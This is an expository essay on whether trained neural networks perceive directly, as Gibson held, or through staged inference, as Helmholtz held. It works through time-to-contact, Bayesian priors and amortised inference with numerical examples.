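# Direct tuning or staged inference in learned neural representations

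## The two theories of perception and the question about networks

Perception is how an animal comes to know its surroundings from the light, sound, pressure and chemicals that reach its sense organs. Psychologists and philosophers have long disagreed about whether it requires inference. Inferential (or indirect) theories hold that sensory signals don't fully specify the surroundings, so the perceiver must fill in the rest from memory and assumptions. Direct theories, whose best-known advocate was the American psychologist James J. Gibson (1904–1979), hold that the signals already contain patterns that specify the surroundings, and the perceiver only has to detect them.

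Artificial neural networks, computer programs that learn a task from examples, are a new kind of case in this dispute. A network can learn to detect whether an image contains a face, or whether an object is about to hit the camera. It may respond directly to some structure in the image, or it may first compute other information, such as the object's distance, and derive the answer from that. Researchers can examine the network's internal workings to look for the difference.

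### How a neural network works

A neural network consists of many simple units in successive layers. Each unit holds a number, its activation. When the input is an image, the activations of the first layer are the brightness values of the pixels. A unit in the next layer multiplies each activation it receives from the layer before by a weight (a number specific to that connection), adds the products and a constant, and applies a fixed rule to the total. One common rule turns negative totals into zero and leaves positive ones unchanged.

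Suppose a unit receives input from two neighbouring pixels, with a weight of +1 for the left pixel, −1 for the right and a constant of −0.2. If the left pixel has brightness 0.9 and the right 0.1, the total is 0.6, and so is the activation. If the two pixels are equally bright, the total is −0.2 and the activation is zero. The unit therefore responds to an edge that is brighter on the left. Researchers use the word feature for a property of the input that a unit, or a pattern across several units, responds to. Units in later layers combine the activations of earlier ones and can respond to much more complicated features, such as a face.

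The calculation from the first layer to the last is the forward pass, and the last layer holds the answer. Training starts from random weights. The training program runs a forward pass on an example whose correct answer is known and expresses the error as a single number, the loss. If the network's answer is 1.5 and the correct answer is 2, a squared-error loss is 0.25. The program then calculates how the loss would change if each weight changed slightly, and adjusts each weight slightly in the direction that lowers the loss. It repeats this over thousands or millions of examples.

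In ordinary training of this kind, the loss depends only on the answer, so the middle layers are free to compute whatever helps produce it. Some of their activations may be representations, meaning internal states that carry information about something and that later layers use because they carry it. But having several layers does not make a network inferential, because each layer is a step of arithmetic that need not correspond to any fact about the world.

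### Helmholtz and the inverse problem

Light from a three-dimensional scene forms a two-dimensional image on the retina, the light-sensitive surface at the back of the eye, and many different scenes would form the same image. An object 1 m wide at a distance of 20 m fills the same angle of view as one 2 m wide at 40 m or a 10 cm toy at 2 m. Although the laws of optics determine which image a scene will produce, they are not enough to identify the scene from its image. Vision scientists call the task of recovering the scene the inverse problem.

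The German physicist and physiologist Hermann von Helmholtz gave the classic inferential account of how perceivers cope with this ambiguity. In *The Facts of Perception*, a lecture of 1878, he described sensations as signs of their causes, not images of them. An image resembles its object, but a sign only has to be the same whenever the same object appears under the same conditions. Different causes can still produce the same sign. Helmholtz pointed out that a mixture of red and green-blue light gives the same sensation of white as a mixture of yellow and ultramarine. Patton (2018) explains in *Helmholtz's Physiological Psychology* that Helmholtz likened a nerve fibre to an insulated telegraph wire, which carries only a signal of how strongly it is stimulated. That signal does not include an object's distance or position, so the perceiver has to infer them with the help of experience and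 memory.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Hermann von Helmholtz* reproduces one of Helmholtz's examples about touch. If a person touches a table with two fingers and feels a grain of sand under each, the person supposes there are two grains. If the person presses the two fingers together with a single grain between them, the same two nerves may carry the same sensations, but the person supposes there is one grain. The conclusion depends on both the sensations and the person's awareness of where the fingers are.

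Helmholtz called such processes unconscious inferences and described them as syllogisms. The major premise is a general rule learned from many past experiences, none of which the perceiver still remembers. The minor premise is the new sense impression. The perceiver applies the rule to the impression and concludes that an object is in a certain place. He compared this to understanding one's native language, which speakers do effortlessly and without knowing which examples taught them the meaning of each word. By 1878 he had stopped using the phrase "unconscious inference" because Schopenhauer and his followers had attached it to an idea he thought obscure and unjustified, but he kept the account.

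His contemporary Ewald Hering held that people perceive real objects directly and that the ability to see depth is inborn. These claims are separate, because an inborn mechanism could still combine evidence with assumptions, and a learned one could detect a pattern without combining anything.

A century later, the psychologist Irvin Rock put the inferential theory in a form that experiments could test. Rock (1997), in *Indirect Perception*, describes an arrangement of small objects that stand closer together vertically than horizontally. Seen from the front, they group into columns. From far enough to one side, perspective makes the horizontal gaps in the retinal image smaller than the vertical ones, so observers should see rows if grouping follows the image. Rock and his colleague Brosgole found that grouping followed the perceived spacing. Rock concluded that people perceive depth and spacing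 first and that grouping uses the result.

A critic could reply that the perceptions of grouping and depth are both responses to the same rich pattern of light, and that neither affects the other. Rock had an answer in a related case, where an object's perceived shape depends on its perceived orientation. Gravity, a tilted visual frame or the observer's own body axes can each determine the perceived orientation, and the perceived shape changes with it in each case. One intermediate perception with several causes is a simpler explanation than a separate direct response to each cause. This is a good argument for an intermediate stage, although it rests on observers' reports rather than direct observation of the stage.

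### Gibson and the pickup of invariants

Gibson denied that the input is poor. According to *Direct Perception*, a textbook by the psychologists Claire Michaels and Claudia Carello (1981) that takes his side, the input looks poor only because theorists have described it as a series of frozen pictures. A photograph of a moving car does not show whether the car is going forwards or backwards, but the eye receives light whose structure changes continuously as things move and as the animal moves. Gibson came to this view partly by thinking about pilots. According to *Gibson's Ecological View of Psychology*, the lines of flow in the visual scene are important to pilots for finding the landing point and judging height and speed.

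In an unpublished manuscript, *"Information" in Visual Theory*, Gibson (1969) distinguished the information in sensory input from the information in the optic array, which is the structured light that surrounds a point of observation. He thought people confused these two meanings of "information", and his theory concerned the second. *Ecological Psychology and Enactivism* (Read and Szokolszky, 2020) takes as its starting point Gibson's remark that perception does not rest on having sensations but "is surely based on detecting information".

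The patterns that a perceiver detects are invariants, which stay the same while other things change and which specify some property of the environment. Michaels and Carello give the example of a melody. In the first three notes of "Three Blind Mice", the second note has 0.891 times the frequency of the first, the third has 0.794 times the frequency of the first, and the third lasts twice as long as each of the others. These ratios are the same in every key and at every tempo.

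Coal looks black even in sunlight, when it reflects far more light than in the shade. An inferential theorist would say that the visual system corrects for the illumination. A Gibsonian looks for something in the light that stays the same when the illumination changes, such as the ratio between neighbouring patches. If the coal reflects 5% of the light that falls on it and the paper beside it 80%, the paper reflects 16 times as much light as the coal in both shade and sun. Rock's findings are a problem for the simplest version of this proposal, because the ratio between two regions that are adjacent on the retina stops determining how light they look once the observer can see that they lie at different depths. A Gibsonian therefore has to find a more complex invariant that includes the cues to depth.

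Movement matters to both theories. Helmholtz compared each movement of the eyes or hands to an experiment that tests the perceiver's understanding of how things are arranged. For Gibson, movement exposes more of the structure in the light, so a step to the side resolves what was ambiguous from one position.

Gibson's account of the brain is less definite. In 1966 he suggested that "the whole system of input and output resonates to the external information" (quoted in Ryan and Gallagher, 2020, *Between Ecological Psychology and Enactivism*), and that the brain does not construct information out of sensations. A string resonates when a sound of the right frequency sets it vibrating, and a radio circuit resonates to the station it is tuned to. Michaels and Carello remark that an engineer would find it odd to be asked where in the radio the station is. The radio contains no copy of the station,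 only a circuit in a state that lets it respond. Gibson thought the radio was an inadequate model because somebody has to turn its knobs, whereas a perceiver is a "self-tuning system".

Michaels and Carello concede that the biology is the least developed part of the theory, and Ryan and Gallagher, writing some forty years later, still call resonance theoretically underdeveloped. They also show that both sides have used the idea. The psychologist Roger Shepard used it to describe a brain full of internal representations, which can resonate to one another when no outside stimulus is present, as in imagination. Critics such as Ullman, Fodor and Pylyshyn questioned whether the word "direct" ruled anything out.

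### The planimeter and the ruler

The obvious objection to Gibson's idea of direct detection is that complex properties must come from simple ones, so that one must know some lengths before one can know an area. Runeson (1977), in *On the possibility of "smart" perceptual mechanisms*, replied with a mechanical example, the polar planimeter, which draughtsmen use to measure the area of a flat shape. It has two arms joined by a hinge, with a small wheel beside the hinge. The user fixes the free end of one arm to the paper outside the shape and traces the outline once with the free end of the other. The wheel turns as the arm moves, and its total rotation is proportional to the area.

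The wheel rolls when the tracer arm moves sideways and skids when it moves lengthwise, so its rotation adds up the area the arm sweeps over, with backward sweeps counting as negative. The arm's swinging also contributes, but the arm ends at the same angle it started at, so those contributions cancel. The hinge only travels back and forth along an arc and encloses no area. The total is therefore the area inside the outline, which equals the length of the tracer arm times the net distance the wheel has rolled. With a 15 cm arm, tracing a 6 cm by 4 cm rectangle makes the wheel roll 1.6 cm, and 15 × 1.6 is 24 cm².

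A person finding the area of a rectangle with a ruler measures sides of 6 cm and 4 cm and multiplies them. The two lengths are intermediate variables needed to calculate the area, and an error in either makes the result wrong. Misreading 6 as 7, for example, gives 28 cm² instead of 24 cm². No part of the planimeter registers the length of a side, and its reading halfway round the outline is not part of the answer. The blog post *"Smart" perceptual mechanisms* (2010) observes that getting a length out of the instrument would take an absurd amount of computation, so which quantity counts as simple depends on the device that measures it.

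Michaels and Carello imagine an investigator who is sure that area must be calculated from length. The investigator finds that a planimeter measures length badly and area very well, and concludes that something inside it corrects the poor length data. Michaels and Carello think psychologists have made the same mistake about the brain.

Runeson called instruments like the planimeter smart, because they exploit the peculiarities of one task, and instruments like the ruler rote, because they can serve many tasks if the user supplies the right procedure. He described rote instruments as made of many copies of a few basic components, which work by virtue of how they are connected. The blog post *Runeson on Rote versus Smart Mechanisms* (2010) objects that neural circuits fit this description of rote instruments rather well. The objection applies even more strongly to artificial networks, which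 consist entirely of simple units and adjustable connections. It is not decisive, because simple components might combine to register a complex quantity without representing any simpler fact along the way, as the planimeter's wheel and two rods do.

### An object on a collision course

The same contrast arises in judging when an approaching object will arrive. An object 1 m wide that is 20 m away and moving straight towards the eye at a steady 10 m/s will arrive in 2 seconds.

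For small angles, the visual angle θ is the width divided by the distance, which gives 1/20 or 0.05 radians (about 3 degrees). As the object approaches, the angle grows at a rate r equal to the width times the speed divided by the square of the distance, or 1 × 10/400 = 0.025 radians per second. Dividing the angle by its rate of growth gives 0.05/0.025 = 2 seconds. The width cancels, leaving distance divided by speed. One second later, the angle is 0.1 radians, the rate is 0.1 radians per second and the ratio is 1 second. Psychologists call this ratio tau. It is a natural candidate for a Gibsonian invariant because it specifies the time to contact for an object of any size, provided that the object keeps a steady speed.

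An inferential perceiver could estimate the time in more steps. It assumes a width w, perhaps because the object looks like a familiar kind of thing, and estimates the distance as w/θ and the speed as wr/θ². Dividing distance by speed gives the time. If the assumed width is wrong, the distance and the speed are wrong by the same factor, which cancels: (w/θ) ÷ (wr/θ²) = θ/r. Someone who takes the object to be 2 m wide will place it at 40 m, approaching at 20 m/s, and will still expect it in 2 seconds. If the perceiver assumes a speed instead of deriving one, an error in that speed does not cancel. With the correct width and an assumed speed of 15 m/s, the estimated time is 20/15, or 1.33 seconds.

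| Route | Assumption | Distance | Speed | Time to contact |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Angle divided by its growth rate | Steady approach | Not used | Not used | 2 s |
| Distance and speed from an assumed width | Width 1 m (correct) | 20 m | 10 m/s | 2 s |
| Distance and speed from an assumed width | Width 2 m (wrong) | 40 m | 20 m/s | 2 s |
| Distance from width, speed assumed | Width 1 m (correct), speed 15 m/s (wrong) | 20 m | 15 m/s | 1.33 s |

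Behaviour can show that a perceiver relies on an assumed speed. If the object comes at 5 m/s, it will arrive in 4 seconds, but a perceiver who uses a stored speed of 15 m/s will still answer 1.33 seconds. Answers about time cannot show whether a perceiver uses the ratio or goes through an assumed width, because the two methods always give the same number. Misleading the perceiver about the object's size would not help, and neither would asking for the distance, since a perceiver might work out distance by some other process and never use it for timing.

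The dispute between Helmholtz's followers and Gibson's is therefore, at least in cases like this one, about what happens inside the perceiver, which has made it hard to resolve. It continues today. In *The illusion of internal models in biological movement*, Mangalam (2025) rejects the idea that the brain controls movement using internal models of the body and the world. He complains, among other things, that a theorist with enough free parameters can describe any behaviour as the work of internal representations. The complaint is fair, but the example above suggests that it also applies to theories of direct detection, because a perceiver who did estimate distance and speed would look, from the outside, exactly like a detector of tau.

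A trained network is easier to examine than a brain because researchers can record every activation, repeat the same input as often as they like, and change an internal state to see what happens to the answer. Some researchers have trained networks to detect collisions, which is close to the case discussed here. Such networks show which solutions learning can arrive at, though they don't prove that animals use the same ones.

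Even there, finding an internal quantity that tracks distance would not be enough to tell the theories apart. If the assumed width is fixed, the estimated distance is proportional to 1/θ, so a unit that tracks one also tracks the other. How later layers use the quantity is more informative. Suppose researchers double it, from its value at 20 m to its value at 40 m, and change nothing else. If the network divides distance by speed, its answer should rise from 2 seconds to 4. If it divides the angle by the angle's growth rate, the change amounts to halving the angle, and the answer should fall to 1 second. A network that worked like the planimeter would contain no such quantity to change.

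## What would count as an inference stage

A network that divides an estimated distance by an estimated speed seems to make an inference, while one that divides a visual angle by its rate of growth does not seem to, even though both perform a division. Whether only the first network infers depends on what "inference" means, and people who study perception and machine learning use the word in at least five ways.

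### Five meanings of "inference"

In machine learning, inference usually means running a trained network on a new input, and a single forward pass is enough. Peters, DiCarlo and colleagues (2024), in *How does the primate brain combine generative and discriminative computations in vision?*, use the word almost as broadly. For them, a visual system infers whenever it estimates a hidden fact, such as an object's size or category, from an image. Every network that recognises anything infers in this sense, so this definition cannot distinguish Helmholtz's account from Gibson's.

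Other writers ask whether the process has meaningful parts. Ullman (1980), in *Against Direct Perception*, contrasted the direct theory with the view that mental processes are computations over internal representations. He took direct theorists to claim that the passage from light to percept does not break down into meaningful smaller steps, and he thought it did. His work on motion shows the kind of step he meant. Egan's encyclopedia entry *Vision* describes Ullman's proof that three views of four points determine their three-dimensional arrangement, provided that the points belong to a rigid object, do not all lie in one plane, and appear without perspective. A visual system that uses this result has to match the points across views and then solve for their arrangement.

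Dividing a process into parts does not make those parts inference stages. Gibson also divided seeing into parts, namely the adjustments of the lens, the pupil, the eyes, the head and the moving body. The turning of a planimeter's wheel divides into smaller turns, but none of them stands for a fact from which the area follows. According to Egan, indirect theorists think that some of the intervening steps need a psychological description, in terms of representations, knowledge or memory, while direct theorists think that a description of the nerve cells is enough, however complicated. Egan also warns that "inferential" is a misleading label for all indirect theories. The philosopher George Berkeley, for example, proposed in 1709 that people learn to associate sensations, such as the turning of their eyes, with distances they know from touch and movement, which is a psychological process but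 does not involve drawing a conclusion.

Ordinary reasoning derives a conclusion from premises. Fodor and Pylyshyn (1981), in *How direct is visual perception?*, understand perceptual inference this way, as a process that derives one mental representation from others. According to Hatfield (2001), in *Perception as Unconscious Inference*, Alhazen (Ibn al-Haytham) argued around 1030 that the faculty of judgement works out an object's size by combining its visual angle with its distance, so quickly and habitually that nobody notices. If the premises are an angle of 0.05 radians and a distance of 20 m, the conclusion is a size of 1 m.

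Since the 1990s many vision scientists have described perception as weighing evidence against a prior. Orlandi's *Bayesian Perception Is Ecological Perception* gives a standard example. A shaded disc in a picture may be a bump lit from above or a hollow lit from below, and people usually see a bump. On the Bayesian account, the visual system gives each hypothesis a prior probability and multiplies it by the likelihood, which is the probability of the image if the hypothesis is true. The products, scaled to add up to 1, are the posterior probabilities. Suppose the prior is 0.8 for the bump and 0.2 for the hollow, and the likelihood is 0.5 for both. The posterior for the bump is then 0.8, the same as its prior, because the likelihoods are equal. If a further detail, such as a cast shadow, makes the likelihoods 0.1 for the bump and 0.9 for the hollow, the products are 0.08 and 0.18, and the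 hollow becomes more probable, with a posterior of 0.69.

This account does not specify how the system obtains the likelihoods. In the most demanding sense of inference, the one closest to Helmholtz's, the system obtains them from a model of how scenes produce images, and it perceives by inverting that model.

### Discriminative and generative models

Peters and colleagues explain the difference with an imaginary world in which a graphics program draws a single bear. The bear is either a large real one or a small toy, at some distance from the viewer. The viewer has to estimate the bear's size and distance from the image.

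A discriminative solution is a learned function that maps images directly to answers. Researchers can train a network on many images with known sizes and distances, and whatever the network learns about bears is implicit in its weights. A generative solution uses a model of how the images arise, which includes how common each kind of bear is, how large each kind is, and how size and distance determine the image. One simple way to use such a model is to draw a guess from the prior, calculate how probable the image would be if the guess were true, and accept the guess if that probability is high enough or guess again if it isn't.

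Suppose the bear in the image fills 0.1 radians. A toy 0.3 m tall at a distance of 10 m would fill only 0.03 radians, so the system rejects that guess. It accepts a 0.3 m toy at 3 m and a 2 m real bear at 20 m. If nine bears in ten are toys, and toys and real bears are equally likely to be at a distance that fits the image, about nine in ten of the accepted guesses will be toys, which matches the posterior.

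If the viewer moves from a toy shop to a forest, the generative system needs to change only its estimate of how common toys are (and perhaps of the usual distances), because its model of size and perspective still holds. A discriminative network trained in the toy shop may have to learn its mapping again. But it answers in one pass and doesn't process facts that the task doesn't need, whereas the generative system's guessing may take a long time.

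Peters and colleagues, who come in roughly equal numbers from the two camps, warn that the familiar versions of these solutions are corner cases. Discriminative models can contain loops, although people picture them as networks that pass signals in one direction only. A one-directional network can also approximate any function, including the one from images to the answers a generative model would give, although people picture generative models as looping to compare predictions with the image. Researchers call training a fast network to produce those answers amortised inference.

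A network's wiring and accuracy are not enough to show whether it infers in Helmholtz's sense. A one-pass network could reach the right posterior by first representing sizes and distances, or without representing either.

### Fodor and Pylyshyn's argument

Fodor and Pylyshyn tried to show that perception of the surroundings must be inferential, whatever the details of the mechanism. Their argument has five premises:

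1. Unless something limits which properties can be invariants and which processes can be pickup, the claim that perception is the pickup of invariants excludes nothing.
2. The only workable limit is that perceivers pick up what their sense organs respond to directly, which in vision means certain properties of the light.
3. Detecting a property of the light is a different state from perceiving something about the surroundings, and it is a cause of that perception.
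4. The mere fact that a property of the light is correlated with a property of the surroundings does not explain how a perceiver gets from one to the other.
5. Inference is the only process that anyone has proposed for making this step.

The opening premise rests on what they call the trivialisation problem. All shoes share the property of being a shoe, and that property stays the same in every light and from every angle. A theorist could therefore say that people recognise shoes by picking up this invariant. The theorist could also say that the art historian Bernard Berenson identified genuine Leonardos by picking up the property of having been painted by Leonardo. Because an explanation of this kind can be given for anything, it explains nothing.

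Fodor and Pylyshyn look in Gibson's writings for a workable restriction on what can be perceived directly and find none. Gibson limited direct perception to "ecological" properties, but he characterised these as the ones that animals like us can perceive, which is circular. Limiting it to properties that laws link to light excludes Gibson's affordances, the actions that an object makes possible for an animal. Edible things, for example, look so different from one another that there is presumably no law about how they structure light. Limiting it to whatever seems immediately given in experience has the opposite fault, because people notice that something is edible much more readily than they notice a texture gradient. Turvey, Shaw and colleagues defended Gibson by arguing that laws do connect affordances to light. They pointed out that Fodor and Pylyshyn had accepted that direct perception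 of affordances is possible if such laws exist.

Fodor and Pylyshyn propose testing their own restriction with an experiment that breaks the correlation between the light and the scene. People see objects when a hologram supplies the light without the objects, but see nothing when the lamp is turned off and the objects remain. Perceivers therefore detect the light. By the same reasoning, illusions matter more than Gibson allowed, because in an illusion the signal occurs without the thing it normally signals.

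Fodor and Pylyshyn illustrate the step from light to surroundings with a bird that flies into a window. The bird receives light that would be enough to tell a person that there is a pane of glass, but they say it doesn't know what such light goes with. On their view, a correlation affects a perceiver only once the perceiver represents it, for instance as a premise. They also argue that inference can explain mistakes. People who infer from a thing's smell and colour that it is edible will sometimes be wrong because the generalisation has exceptions. A direct theorist needs some other account of these mistakes, and Fodor and Pylyshyn could not find one.

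The argument is strong against a theory that leaves "pickup" undefined, but weaker as a proof that a separate inference stage exists, as the collision example shows. A network that computes the ratio tau produces a number that is both a property of the light and, for a steady approach, the time to contact. If the network uses that number to trigger a dodge at the right moment, it has no further step in which to infer the time from the ratio. Fodor and Pylyshyn would presumably answer that something must connect the ratio with arrival. In a trained network, however, training makes that connection by adjusting the weights until the dodge comes at the right moment. The correlation has then shaped the network without being represented in it as a premise, a possibility they did not rule out.

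Their claim that inference was the only candidate described the state of the field in 1981. The argument from underdetermination, which Ritchie calls the classic support for unconscious inference, has the same gap. The argument is that because an image fits many scenes, vision must use premises that represent previous knowledge. But a fixed preference for one interpretation would also remove the ambiguity, and a preference need not represent anything.

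### The mirror problem

Fodor and Pylyshyn acknowledged that their own view could also be called empty. Inferences need premises, so any inferential theory has to allow that perceivers detect some things without inference. If theorists may decide freely which things those are, the claim that perception is inferential is as uninformative as the claim that it is direct.

The difficulty is especially acute in neural networks. A unit that responds to an edge between two neighbouring pixels can be described as making an inference, with its weights as a general rule ("where the left pixel is brighter by more than 0.2, there is an edge"), the two pixels as evidence and the activation as the conclusion. This description is consistent with the arithmetic. A similar one can be given for every unit in every layer, and even for a thermostat.

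For Hatfield, a theory that compares perception to inference is an explanation only if it describes the premises and the conclusion, explains how the system comes to have the premises, accounts for the process that leads from them to the conclusion, and explains how reaching the conclusion amounts to perceiving. The edge unit's supposed rule exists only in the behaviour it is meant to explain. A network in which one state carried distance, another carried angle, and a later layer multiplied them would be different, because researchers could identify each premise separately and check how changing it affected the conclusion.

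### Whether a built-in bias is a premise

Orlandi and the philosopher Michael Rescorla disagree about the assumptions that perceivers bring to an image. Orlandi accepts that the visual system behaves as though it assumed that light comes from above, and that Bayesian models describe this behaviour well, but denies that the system draws an inference. Orlandi counts a process as inferential only if it operates on states that have content, as premises do, and follows some represented principle. Otherwise, one state regularly following another is only association.

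For Orlandi, the early stages of vision consist of detectors, states that track what is present and cause something else to happen. Representations must also guide action, be capable of being false, and be partly independent of what is currently present, like a driver's navigation device that stands in for the city. Priors do not meet this standard either, because they are biases in how the system passes from one state to the next. Orlandi points out that scientists have built Bayesian models of the nerve cells in salamander and rabbit retinas, though nobody supposes that those cells reason.

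Orlandi also argues that priors explain less than they seem to. Before a Bayesian system can compare the bump with the hollow, something must narrow an unlimited range of possible scenes to those two. General assumptions about lighting cannot do it, so the incoming signal must. If the signal can reduce the possibilities to two, it might reduce them to one. Orlandi therefore recommends studying the statistics of natural scenes. For example, a grey disc on a light background looks darker than an identical disc on a dark background. Measurements of many natural images show that light surroundings usually go with light targets, so a target that sends out less light than is usual for its bright surroundings is probably a darker surface under stronger light. In Orlandi's view, people see it as darker because that is the usual cause of such an image, and we can explain this without appealing to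 knowledge stored in the viewer.

Rescorla, in a review of Orlandi's book *The Innocent Eye*, replies that a prior can still help explain perception even if we can explain where the prior comes from. A physicist can explain a planet's acceleration by the force on it, and explain that force by the masses of other bodies, and the force is still part of the explanation. He regards Orlandi's view as a kind of instrumentalism, in which talk of priors is useful for predicting percepts but describes nothing real. He argues against it by citing experiments in which the supposed priors changed. Adams, Graf and Ernst altered people's assumption that light comes from above by exposing them to unusual lighting. Beierholm, Quartz and Shams reported that the prior and the likelihood can change independently of each other. This makes sense if the prior is a real component. Orlandi can say only that the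 wiring is now different, and Rescorla objects that this doesn't explain why a particular history of stimulation should produce a particular wiring.

This complaint has less force for artificial networks, because the training procedure specifies how each example changes each weight. But the procedure does not settle whether the changed weights amount to a new prior, and Rescorla's evidence is the right kind for that question. Rescorla also concedes that it is unclear in what sense a visual system, which presumably does not manipulate symbols for numbers, could encode a probability. Mole and Zhao (2015) agree with Orlandi that experiments can test whether past experience influences vision without being represented, but they argue that the results count against Orlandi's hypothesis.

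### Whether networks infer literally

Unlike Orlandi, Kiefer (2017) argues in *Literal Perceptual Inference* that certain networks infer in the full sense of the word, and that Helmholtz didn't need to hesitate to call percepts "conclusions". His case depends on replacing the syllogism with an account of reasoning from the philosopher Gilbert Harman.

A person who believes P, and believes that P implies Q, may give up the implication rather than accept Q if Q is absurd. Logic does not determine which belief to give up, so Harman described inference as a change in one's whole view. The premises are everything one believed before, and the conclusion is everything one believes afterwards. The change should make the beliefs more coherent as an explanation while altering as few of them as possible. Kiefer extends this to degrees of belief and argues that several learning networks carry out exactly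 this process. One is the network that Geoffrey Hinton and Terrence Sejnowski described in 1983, in which units stand for hypotheses and the weight between two units reflects how well their hypotheses fit together. The network updates its units one at a time and tends to settle into combinations of states with little conflict.

One objection is that if inference is by definition a process that tends to give true results, nobody could ever infer badly. Kiefer replies that apparent errors are often sound reasoning about the wrong problem. Suppose again that nine bears in ten are toys, and that the fur in an image is four times as likely on a real bear. The odds are then 9 to 4 in favour of a toy. Someone who forgets how common toys are will get odds of 4 to 1 for a real bear, which would be correct if toys and real bears were equally common. Kiefer admits that this reply needs more defence.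 It also makes inference easy to attribute, because one can redescribe almost any mistake as a correct answer to some other question.

In *Unconscious Inference Theories of Cognitive Achievement*, the philosophers Kirk Ludwig and Wade Munroe set a higher standard. They argue that an account of inference has to distinguish it from association, allow for bad inferences, and make it something a person does. Conforming to the rules of probability is neither necessary nor sufficient for inference. On the view they adopt, a transition is an inference because the subject takes the premises to support the conclusion and draws it for that reason.

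A subsystem of the brain seems unable to meet this condition unless it contains a homunculus, a little observer that does the taking. Ludwig and Munroe argue that no subsystem has what it would need to be such an observer. They also pose a dilemma. If a person's ability to see sizes must be explained by inference, so must the subsystem's ability to infer, and the explanations never end. If the subsystem's ability needs no such explanation, perhaps the person's doesn't either.

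Ludwig and Munroe still find it useful to describe some visual processes as inference. In the Ponzo illusion, two bars of equal length lie across a drawing of a railway track, and the upper one looks longer. If the visual system works out size by multiplying visual angle by distance, and the converging rails make the upper bar seem 25% farther away, that bar should look 25% longer. The prediction needs only a causal process that multiplies two quantities. They call such processes inference facsimiles. They think that calling them inference describes how the system is organised but adds nothing to the causal explanation.

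They have a good objection to the idea that a part of the brain reasons as a person does, and it would apply equally to a layer of a network. The objection leaves open whether a network contains the organisation that the facsimile describes, and whether it does is enough to distinguish the rival accounts of the collision detector. An inference stage in this modest sense is a step that combines represented intermediate variables, or evidence and prior assumptions, to yield a new represented conclusion, without any part of the network having to take one thing to support another.

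### Signs that researchers can test for

**The network represents, uses and recombines intermediate variables.** This sign bears on whether the network infers a conclusion from premises. If a network represents distance and uses it to judge size, then changing the represented distance from 20 m to 40 m, with the visual angle fixed at 0.05 radians, should change its estimate of size from 1 m to 2 m. At an angle of 0.1 radians, the same change should take the estimate from 2 m to 4 m, which would show that the network combines distance with angle. The evidence is stronger if the network also uses the same represented distance for another judgement, such as time to contact. A network that only passes a single intermediate quantity along to its answer has meaningful steps, as Ullman required, but provides weaker evidence that it draws a conclusion from several premises.

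Like Fodor and Pylyshyn's hologram, the experiment breaks a correlation, but it does so inside the network. It separates the image from the represented distance to find out which one the answer follows. A negative result needs careful interpretation, because a network may use variables other than the ones a researcher would choose, and a search for "distance" could miss them. Peters and colleagues make a similar point about a graphics program, which could draw identical bears from a list of points on the bear's surface, with no entry for size.

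**Priors that researchers can alter separately.** This sign concerns the weighing of evidence against a prior. In the shaded disc example, the prior odds were 4 to 1 in favour of a bump. If a researcher changes them to 1 to 1 and leaves the likelihoods unchanged, the posterior odds should fall by a factor of four for every image. An image that gave 4 to 1 should now give 1 to 1, and one that gave 4 to 9 should give 1 to 9.

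Such a uniform shift is easy to produce, however. In many networks that choose between two answers, the total in the final unit equals the natural logarithm of the odds, so lowering the unit's constant by 1.39 divides the odds by four for every image. This constant looks much like what Orlandi means by a bias. A prior about something the network is not asked to report would be more convincing. If one internal state carried the assumption that light comes from above, reversing that state should make the network report bumps as hollows and ridges as grooves, without changing judgements that do not depend on shading.

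**Rival explanations that suppress each other** are a sign relevant to inverting a generative model. Suppose a patch of wall is dark if it has dark paint or lies in shadow, and each is independently true of 10% of patches. Out of 100 patches, 10 have dark paint and 10 are in shadow, with 1 patch counted in both groups, so 19 are dark. Given only that a patch is dark, the probability of dark paint is 10/19, or 53%. If the viewer then learns that the patch is in shadow, the probability of dark paint falls back to 10%, because the shadow already accounts for the darkness.

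Researchers could look for this by strengthening a network's representation of shadow while keeping the image the same, and checking whether its estimated probability of dark paint falls. They would also need to repeat the test with the patch hidden. Shadow and paint are independent, so when the patch is hidden, learning about the shadow should leave the probability of dark paint at 10%. A network that had only learned to give one answer at a time would lower it in both cases. A network that passed both tests might still be using amortised inference, in which training has given a one-pass network the right pattern of answers. To show that the network itself inverts a generative model, researchers would have to find the part that predicts the image from its possible causes, and show that the answer depends on it.

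## What theory says a network must compute

Ordinary training pushes any sufficiently flexible network towards the answers an ideal Bayesian perceiver would give, however the network computes them. Matching those answers therefore does not show that a network reached them by inference.

### Why training favours Bayesian answers

Consider all the training examples that share one particular image. Because the image fits several scenes, the correct answers differ from example to example, but the network has to give a single answer y to all of them. If m is the average of the correct answers and V is their variance, the average squared error is

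(y − m)² + V

The network cannot change V, so the loss is lowest when y equals m. If the examples are a fair sample of the world, m is the posterior mean, the average of the possible answers weighted by their posterior probabilities.

In the bear example, an image that fills 0.1 radians comes from a toy at 3 m nine times in ten and from a real bear at 20 m otherwise. The answer with the lowest average squared error is 0.9 × 3 + 0.1 × 20 = 4.7 m, with an error of 26.0. Answering 3 m, which is usually right, gives 28.9. The loss produces this compromise even though no bear is ever 4.7 m away, so the answer does not represent a belief about any particular scene.

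For tasks with a fixed set of classes, the usual loss is cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the probability the network gives the correct class. If the network gives "toy" a probability q, its average loss on this image is −0.9 ln q − 0.1 ln(1 − q). This is lowest when 0.9/q = 0.1/(1 − q), so q = 0.9, which is the posterior probability. The loss there is 0.33, compared with 0.47 at q = 0.99 and 0.69 at q = 0.5.

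Real networks only approach these values, and only with enough units, enough examples and a training run that finds a good solution. The derivation places no constraint on how the network computes its answer. A table listing the average answer for every possible image would satisfy it perfectly without any intermediate variables, though the table would be impossibly large.

### Amortised inference

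Amortised inference deliberately uses this result to move the slow computation into training. In simple cases the one-pass answer is exact. Suppose a quantity has a prior mean of 0 and a variance of 1, and an instrument with a noise variance of 1 gives a reading of 6. An iterative method starts with a guess of 0. At each step it adds a quarter of the difference between the guess's distance from the reading and its distance from the prior mean. The guesses are 1.5, 2.25, 2.625 and so on, approaching the posterior mean of 3. A single unit with a weight of 0.5 computes 3 from the reading in one pass.

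The iterative method uses a small generative model to predict what the instrument would read if the guess were right, then compares the prediction with the actual reading. The unit makes no prediction. Its weight is the prior variance divided by the sum of the prior and noise variances. This weight would still be 0.5 if both variances were 3, so nothing in the unit represents the prior or the noise separately.

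Peters and colleagues use a similar case to show that the labels "discriminative" and "generative" can be ambiguous. One modeller fits a linear network to examples, and another derives the same weights by working out the posterior of a generative model. The first network looks discriminative and the second generative, yet they are identical. How each modeller found the weights makes no difference to what the network does when it runs.

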